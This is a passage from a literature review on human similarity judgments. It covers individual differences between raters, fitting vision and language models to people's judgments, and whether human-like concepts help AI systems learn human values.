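Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters in total to test how much a few of a person's answers help to predict the rest. For each new person, a network estimated a short description from 10 to 20 judgments and used it to predict the others. In one dataset, 504 people picked the odd one out of three faces. A model of the average person predicted 58.8% of their choices, and a model adjusted to each person after 20 triplets predicted 65.0%. On face similarity, the adjusted model also beat the majority vote of about 23 other people who had seen the same triplet.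 A majority vote removes nearly all the random noise, so its errors must include stable differences between people.

Noise is still a large part of the data. In another of the datasets, 1,682 people arranged faces by how similar their personalities seemed, placing similar ones close together. One half of a person's arrangements correlated at only 0.309 with the other half. The correlation was 0.295 for the average of other people's arrangements and 0.338 for the personal model.

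Higashi also compared different forms that individual differences could take. For faces, it was enough to assume that everyone uses the same dimensions but weights them differently, much as in Nosofsky's account of context. For ratings of artworks, some people also valued the opposite end of a dimension from the majority, including 28% of raters on the main dimension, which runs from abstract to figurative art.

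That second result concerns preferences and does not carry over directly to similarity. Someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it can agree that an abstract painting and a portrait are very dissimilar. Reversing a dimension changes which end a person prefers but does not change the distances between items. Personal weights are therefore a more plausible starting point for similarity than for preferences, although people might also combine dimensions in different ways.

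### Fitting DreamSim to one person

Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, fitted such weights to eight people. All eight had viewed about 9,000 photographs of their own and 1,000 shared ones during functional MRI scans. They also had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 of the shared photographs by similarity. DreamSim stays frozen, and each person $k$ gets a weight for each of the 1,792 entries of its embedding $e$:

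$$S_k(i,j)=\cos(w_k\odot e_i,\;w_k\odot e_j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Training standardizes the model's similarities and the person's, minimizes the mean squared difference between them, and penalizes weights that move away from 1. For standardized lists, the mean squared difference equals $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, so it is the RSA loss in another form.

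On photographs not used for fitting, the rank correlation with the person's own judgments rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.245 to 0.314. Some of this gain may not be specific to the individual. DreamSim was trained on choices between synthetic variants of one prompt, while these people arranged photographs of varied scenes, so anyone's arrangements might have improved it. Fitting one set of weights to the average of the other seven people's judgments would show how much of the gain is individual.

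The researchers then used the personal models to train brain encoders, networks that predict a person's brain activity from an image. A hundred photographs are too few for this, so DreamSim supplied similarities for all pairs of the roughly 9,000 photographs in each person's training set. The loss is

$$L=10\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat Y^{\text{teacher}},\hat Y^{\text{student}})+2\,\bigl[1-r(S^{\text{student}},S^{\text{DreamSim}})\bigr]$$

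The first term keeps the predicted activity $\hat Y$ close to that of a frozen copy of the original encoder. The second is an RSA loss that aligns the similarities between predicted activity patterns with DreamSim's. Chong and colleagues trained each encoder once with the original, population-level DreamSim and once with the personal version.

The middle column of the table gives the average rank correlation with a person's own judgments. For the last column, the researchers compared every pair of participants to check whether people with similar judgments of the photographs also have similar models.

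| Model | Own judgments | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.192 | −0.03 |
| Encoder, population DreamSim | 0.287 | −0.10 |
| Encoder, personal DreamSim | 0.377 | 0.51 |
| Personal DreamSim alone | 0.314 | 0.77 |

Population-level training brought the encoders closer to each person's judgments, but only personal training also reproduced the differences between people. Reproducing those differences is better evidence for individual structure than the higher average score, because a general adjustment to the task would not reproduce which pairs of people judge similarly. However, the eight people form only 28 pairs, which are not independent because each person belongs to seven of them.

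The original encoders already differed from person to person. These differences matched the differences in measured brain activity (0.84), but neither set of differences matched those in judgments. After personal training, the encoder differences no longer significantly matched those in brain activity. Accuracy at predicting brain activity fell by 9.2% on average, compared with 7.1% after population-level training. Chong and colleagues compare this loss with an average gain of 190% in agreement with judgments. The average correlation with judgments roughly doubled, but the 190% figure averages each person's relative gain, so people whose correlations started near zero can have a large effect on it.

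### Who supplied the judgments

Most of the training data come from a few sources. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supplied the judgments for THINGS, NIGHTS and ImageNet-HSJ. *Levels* also recruited its participants online, and the people who judged the social video clips were mostly young and came from one US university's research platform. Tversky's participants were Israeli college students. The THINGS concepts are American English nouns, which limits the distinctions people elsewhere could express even if they answered the same triplets.

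Even in a large sample, some people can count far more than others. In ImageNet-HSJ, the median person contributed about 0.01% of the trials, while the busiest contributed 1.16%, or roughly 4,500. If the busiest person compared pictures in an unusual way, that habit could have a hundred times the influence of a typical worker's.

Evidence on cultural differences is thin and mixed. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites a study by Suresh and colleagues as showing that human conceptual structure stays consistent across cultures. But Evers and Lakens report counts from an experiment in which Chinese and Australian participants chose which of three drawn faces, one frowning and two smiling, was most like a neutral one. Of the 31 Australians, 14 picked the frowning face, compared with 6 of the 30 Chinese participants. Samples this small, with a single set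 of drawings, can't show how widely the two groups differ.

Higashi's study includes a larger comparison, though of aesthetic ratings. In it, 129 students in Japan and China rated artworks that another group had also rated, and the students differed from one another much less than members of the other group did. Adjusting the model to each person raised its correlation with their ratings by 0.028 for the students and 0.123 for the other group. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might explain this.

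Balancing a sample by age, sex and region might capture less of the variation between people than researchers hope. In the face-triplet data, Higashi could hardly recover a person's sex, age or region of ancestry from the description that predicted their choices. People who judged faces similarly mostly did not share a demographic category. This result applies only to the groups in the sample and doesn't show how people outside it would answer.

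## Language models and human values

Researchers have trained many vision networks on human similarity judgments, but with language models they have mostly just measured how well the models agree with those judgments. Some hope that such agreement would also make AI systems safer, because they think a system needs human concepts before it can learn human values.

### Measuring similarity in language models

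Researchers can compare human similarity judgments with either the vectors a language model computes for words or the answers it gives about those words. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses the vectors from each layer. For 2,539 word triplets, each judged by at least 17 people, it finds which of two words has the higher cosine similarity to the third and measures how often the majority chose the same word. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also uses vectors, and applies the odd-one-out rule from the vision studies to over 450,000 THINGS triplets.

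*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the similarity judgments of 77 open-weight models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, match those of humans. Given the names of 128 THINGS objects, each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third. The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's answers, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to match the embedding fitted to the 4.7 million human THINGS responses. A model's score is the share of variance in the human embedding that its own embedding explains.

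The models differ in many ways, so the researchers used a regression to separate the factors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Wider layers and a longer context window also predicted higher scores. Larger models scored higher (a correlation of 0.45), but size had no significant effect once the regression included the other factors. Models also trained on images scored no better than text-only ones, and image training predicted lower scores in the regression. The effect of instruction tuning also appeared with 213 emotion words.

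A few model families have public checkpoints from successive training stages. Their scores rose after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices between answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had less effect.

These results are correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge. Instruction tuning may have improved the models' answers more than the concepts behind them. A model that often misinterprets the question gives noisy answers, which produce a poor embedding even if its internal vectors are quite human-like. Repeating the comparison with internal vectors would help separate these effects. Agreement with people about common objects doesn't seem to require a very capable model, since fastText, a small and much older word-embedding model, scored notably high, and several open models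 outscored GPT-5.4 despite doing worse on standard benchmarks.

### Ratings and similarity structure

Agreement with human ratings does not guarantee agreement about similarity. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked 211 students and four language models to rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each sentence is. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, as well as plain statements and altered versions that made less sense.

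The researchers first averaged the ratings within each kind of sentence and correlated these averages with the human averages. They then treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, computed the distance between every pair of sentences, and applied RSA to the distances. The table gives the overall correlations with the human data for two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Ratings, prompt 1 | Ratings, prompt 2 | Distances, prompt 1 | Distances, prompt 2 |
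|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The distances agree less well than the ratings in every case except Llama with the first prompt. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations. That may be true, but this study can't show it, because the distances come from the same ratings, not from the models' internal activity.

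The gap could come from the two measures themselves. Suppose people and a model both rate every sentence as easy to understand and hardly any as threatening. This raises the correlation between their average ratings but adds nothing to the distances between sentences, because a rating that is the same for every sentence cancels out. Averaging over many sentences also removes noise that remains in the distances. Comparing distances is still useful because it tests whether a model distinguishes sentences as people do, but the lower scores don't reveal a hidden representation.

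### A benchmark of comparisons between pairs

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested the embedding models used for search and recommendation. They showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more similar. The items were words, pictures or a mixture, and each person made 25 judgments.

Seven text models matched human judgments on 57% to 69% of the comparisons between words, where guessing gives 50%. Five models that handle both images and text matched them on 52% to 57% of comparisons overall. They did best when all the items were pictures (59% to 64%) and worst when all were words, with some scoring below 50%. So learning to match pictures with captions doesn't guarantee that a model's similarities between words will match people's.

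The scores are hard to interpret because people hardly agreed. When exactly two people judged a comparison, they made the same choice 52.8% of the time. Most of these comparisons must mix words and pictures, since the other kinds averaged about nine or ten judgments each. For comparisons with six or more judgments, the reported variances imply that two people would agree about 56% to 62% of the time. The benchmark also has only 100 comparisons between words, so a score near 65% on them has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

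The researchers interpret the disagreement as diversity in how people understand meaning. That is probably true of some of it, but the design also encourages arbitrary answers. The benchmark pairs words at random, so people often have to decide which of two unrelated pairs is more closely related. Roads and Love avoided this problem in ImageNet-HSJ by choosing mostly similar pictures. The comparisons in a training set for language models would need to be chosen with the same care.

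### Training on human similarity ratings

None of these studies trains a language model on human similarity judgments. Fine-tuning one on human odd-one-out answers, or on a full human similarity matrix, seems very rare, if anyone has done it at all.

The closest counterpart is *Pcc-tuning* (2024), which uses sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. After a first stage of contrastive training, it trains the model to maximize the Pearson correlation between the pairs' cosine similarities and their human ratings. This is essentially the RSA loss applied to a list of pairs. The data differ, because separately rated pairs give little information about how a sentence in one pair relates to a sentence in another. The method also has the narrower goal of predicting sentence-similarity ratings better. It does not test whether a more human arrangement of concepts helps on unrelated tasks.

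### A concept-level loss without human judgments

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) changed how a language model learns from ordinary text. Training normally teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and treats every other token as wrong. If the text is "this sticker can be placed", training lowers the score of "attached" as the last word, although it would fit just as well.

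Their method first finds nouns, verbs and adjectives that form a single token, which make up about 24% of the text. For each one, it takes the model's 100 most likely predictions and keeps those that mean nearly the same in context. In one version, a candidate has to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the original word. In the other, an instruction-tuned version of the same model picks the synonyms. If $T^*$ is the resulting set, including the original word, and $S$ is the preceding text, the concept loss is

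$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\log\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S)$$

Suppose the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "attached" 0.15, "positioned" 0.10 and "put" 0.05. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61, and the concept loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The ordinary loss has a slope of −0.80 with respect to the score of "placed" and +0.15 for "attached", so training raises the score of "placed" and lowers that of "attached". The concept loss has slopes of −0.20 and −0.15, so training raises both scores. Zhang and colleagues write that the concept loss encourages a model to spread probability over the synonyms. But it depends only on their total probability, so a model could also lower the loss by putting all the probability on "placed".

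The full loss for these words is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda L_{\text{concept}}$, and all other tokens keep the ordinary loss. The researchers trained nine models on about two million tokens each, then compared the cosine similarities of sentence embeddings with human ratings on nine datasets. The table gives the average rank correlation for some of the models with $\lambda=1$ and synonyms chosen by cosine similarity. The last column shows the results with random words in place of each set of synonyms.

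| Model | Original | Ordinary training | Concept loss | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.442 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.425 | 0.442 | 0.485 | 0.189 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.416 | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.334 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.486 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.417 |

The concept loss beat ordinary training on the same text for all nine models, by about 0.005 to 0.043. The random-word control shows that the synonyms matter. Another control, which gave extra weight to the same nouns, verbs and adjectives under the ordinary loss, matched the human ratings less well than the concept loss did. The synonyms came from the models themselves and human similarity ratings were used only for testing, so agreement with people can improve without training on human similarity judgments.

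The concept loss did little harm to ordinary language modelling. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Over all tokens, it was about the same as for the original models but one to two points higher than after ordinary training on the same text. For nouns, verbs and adjectives alone, the concept loss gave lower perplexity than both the original models and ordinary training. Accuracy rose slightly on multiple-choice questions about science and facts but not on questions about everyday physical and social situations.

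The gains disappeared when the researchers then trained the models contrastively on 50,000 triplets, each made up of a sentence, another that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. After this training, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.805 if it had first been trained with the concept loss and 0.804 if it had first been trained on random words. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences to fit the required relation, so the triplets contain human judgments, though about logic rather than similarity. Anyone who mainly wants good sentence embeddings would gain far more from such triplets than from the concept loss.

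### The argument from concepts to values

In AI safety, value alignment means building systems whose goals fit human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must first align the concepts they use to understand the world. If a system doesn't distinguish the things a person cares about, it can misread what the person wants.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes the argument precise for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In its main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she goes to the restaurant because the only way to the bakery is through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. An observer who assumes she knows every route concludes that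 she prefers fast food.

The proposed solution is to infer Alice's goal $R$ and her picture of the city $\tilde T$ together from her path $\zeta$:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Suppose the observer starts with even odds on which place Alice prefers and, independently, on whether she knows about the building. Alice would reach the bakery only if she prefers it and knows about the building. Once she goes to the restaurant, three equally likely combinations remain. She prefers fast food in two of them, so the observer assigns that preference a probability of two thirds instead of treating it as certain. If Alice later chooses a bakery that she can reach by an ordinary street, only the correct combination remains, in which she prefers the bakery but didn't know about the building.

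Rane and colleagues tested this in simple grid mazes. In the hardest case, the simulated person overlooked the shortcuts and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The observer that inferred only goals was confidently wrong, while the one that also inferred how the person pictured the maze was right. Of 100 people given the same task, 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases.

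The example shows convincingly that ignoring what a person knows can lead to wrong conclusions about their values, but not that an observer has to share the person's concepts. The successful observer knows about the shortcuts but allows for a person who doesn't, so it needs a model of that person's concepts alongside its own. A network trained to match average similarity judgments has only one arrangement of concepts. The researchers also wrote the two possible models of the maze into the program by hand, so the experiment doesn't address how a system would learn them.

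### Learning values from a similarity matrix

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested more directly whether human-like similarities help models learn human values. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. Others rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and difficulty.

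The learner is a simple program with a fixed similarity matrix, taken from one of 20 language models. It goes through two phases:

1. For 1,000 steps, it chooses among ten actions drawn from a set of 25, receives a noisy version of the human rating, and updates its predictions.
2. It then chooses among the other 25 actions without any further feedback.

It predicts ratings for new actions from those of similar actions. In the theoretical version, the prediction is

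$$\hat y=K_*^\top K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the known actions, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new one. For illustration, suppose the learner knows that stealing a quarter has a morality rating of 10 and buying coffee 70, and treats these two actions as unrelated. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its similarity is 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to buying coffee, the predicted rating is 22. If the similarities are the other way round, perhaps because a language model groups actions by whether they involve buying something, the prediction is 58 and the action looks acceptable.

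Language models whose similarities agreed better with people's generally led to better choices among new actions. The rank correlation between agreement and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. Difficulty was the exception, at −0.24. Wynn and colleagues suggest that people have less of a common standard for difficulty because it depends on a person's own abilities.

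The results for the learning phase were weaker. For morality, learners with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50, although the average rating of their choices was higher. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were mostly borderline and that these learners chose the worst actions less often.

Language models differ in many ways besides their similarities, so another experiment varied only the similarities. The researchers gradually blended each language model's matrix with the human one, and the learners' choices improved for every model. For this kind of learner, then, more human-like similarities cause better learning. One reason may be that morality influences how similar people rate morally loaded actions, in which case the human matrix already contains some of the moral information the learner needs. Similarity judgments about photographs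 of objects would help much less in this way.

### Similarity does not determine goals

A control experiment in the same study shows that the matrix does little to determine what a system aims for. The researchers replaced the moral ratings with the length of each description and built a second matrix in which descriptions of similar length count as similar. The table gives the average rating of the chosen actions and, in brackets, the average number of choices rated below 50.

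| Matrix | Rating learned | Learning phase | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 (38) | 71.3 (18) |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 (594) | 51.6 (438) |
| Human | Length | 70.2 (72) | 48.3 (476) |
| Length | Length | 80.4 (31) | 44.3 (531) |

The human matrix is much better for learning morality. But in the learning phase, a learner with the same matrix also learned to favour long descriptions, because its goal came from the ratings, which rewarded length.

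The prediction formula shows that this also holds for harmful goals. If ratings are measured as points above or below 50, reversing every rating reverses every prediction. With the same similarity matrix, a learner rewarded for immoral actions would therefore generalize exactly as well as one rewarded for moral actions. For example, knowing that refusing to pay a taxi driver resembles theft is as useful to someone who wants to steal as to someone who wants to avoid stealing.

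Triplet and representational-similarity losses change the distances between a network's embeddings of different inputs, but no term in them depends on what the system does or which outcomes it prefers. Later training can give a system that uses these embeddings any goal. Human-like concepts could even make a harmful goal easier to learn from a few examples.

Wynn and colleagues call similarity alignment helpful "although not sufficient" for value alignment, which fits their evidence. Their experiments cover 50 actions, one simple kind of learner and ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States. They don't show that human-like similarities are necessary, and one result suggests they aren't. GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated at only 0.40 with people's, but when nine chat models, including GPT-4, chose actions directly from a text prompt, even the worst averaged fewer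 than three immoral choices per run. In this test, agreement with human similarities barely correlated with average reward (0.1). The researchers attribute this to the chat models' extensive training on human preferences.

### Preference training

Preference training supervises what a model produces. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In a common version, a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ by minimizing

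$$-\log\frac{\exp(r_{\text{chosen}})}{\exp(r_{\text{chosen}})+\exp(r_{\text{rejected}})}$$

and the language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. This is the softmax loss from the odd-one-out task with two options instead of three, but the scores belong to answers instead of pairs of items. A person who says that two answers are similar has not said which one is better, so even millions of similarity judgments couldn't replace these comparisons.

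Preference training, by contrast, directly changes behaviour on the requests it covers but doesn't determine how the model will generalize to others. Wynn and colleagues cite concerns that such methods can reduce visibly bad outputs while leaving internal biases in place. Arranging concepts more as humans do might help a model apply preferences to new situations, as it helped the simple learner with new actions. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also questions whether any single mechanism can solve value alignment, and predicts that systems will need several components and regular monitoring.

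Researchers could test whether the two kinds of training work well together by training one copy of a language model on human similarity judgments and another on shuffled judgments, then giving both the same preference training. If the first copy behaved better on unfamiliar requests, that would be much stronger evidence for the safety argument than a correlation across existing models. They would also need to repeat the test with harmful preferences, to see whether human-like concepts make those easier to learn too.
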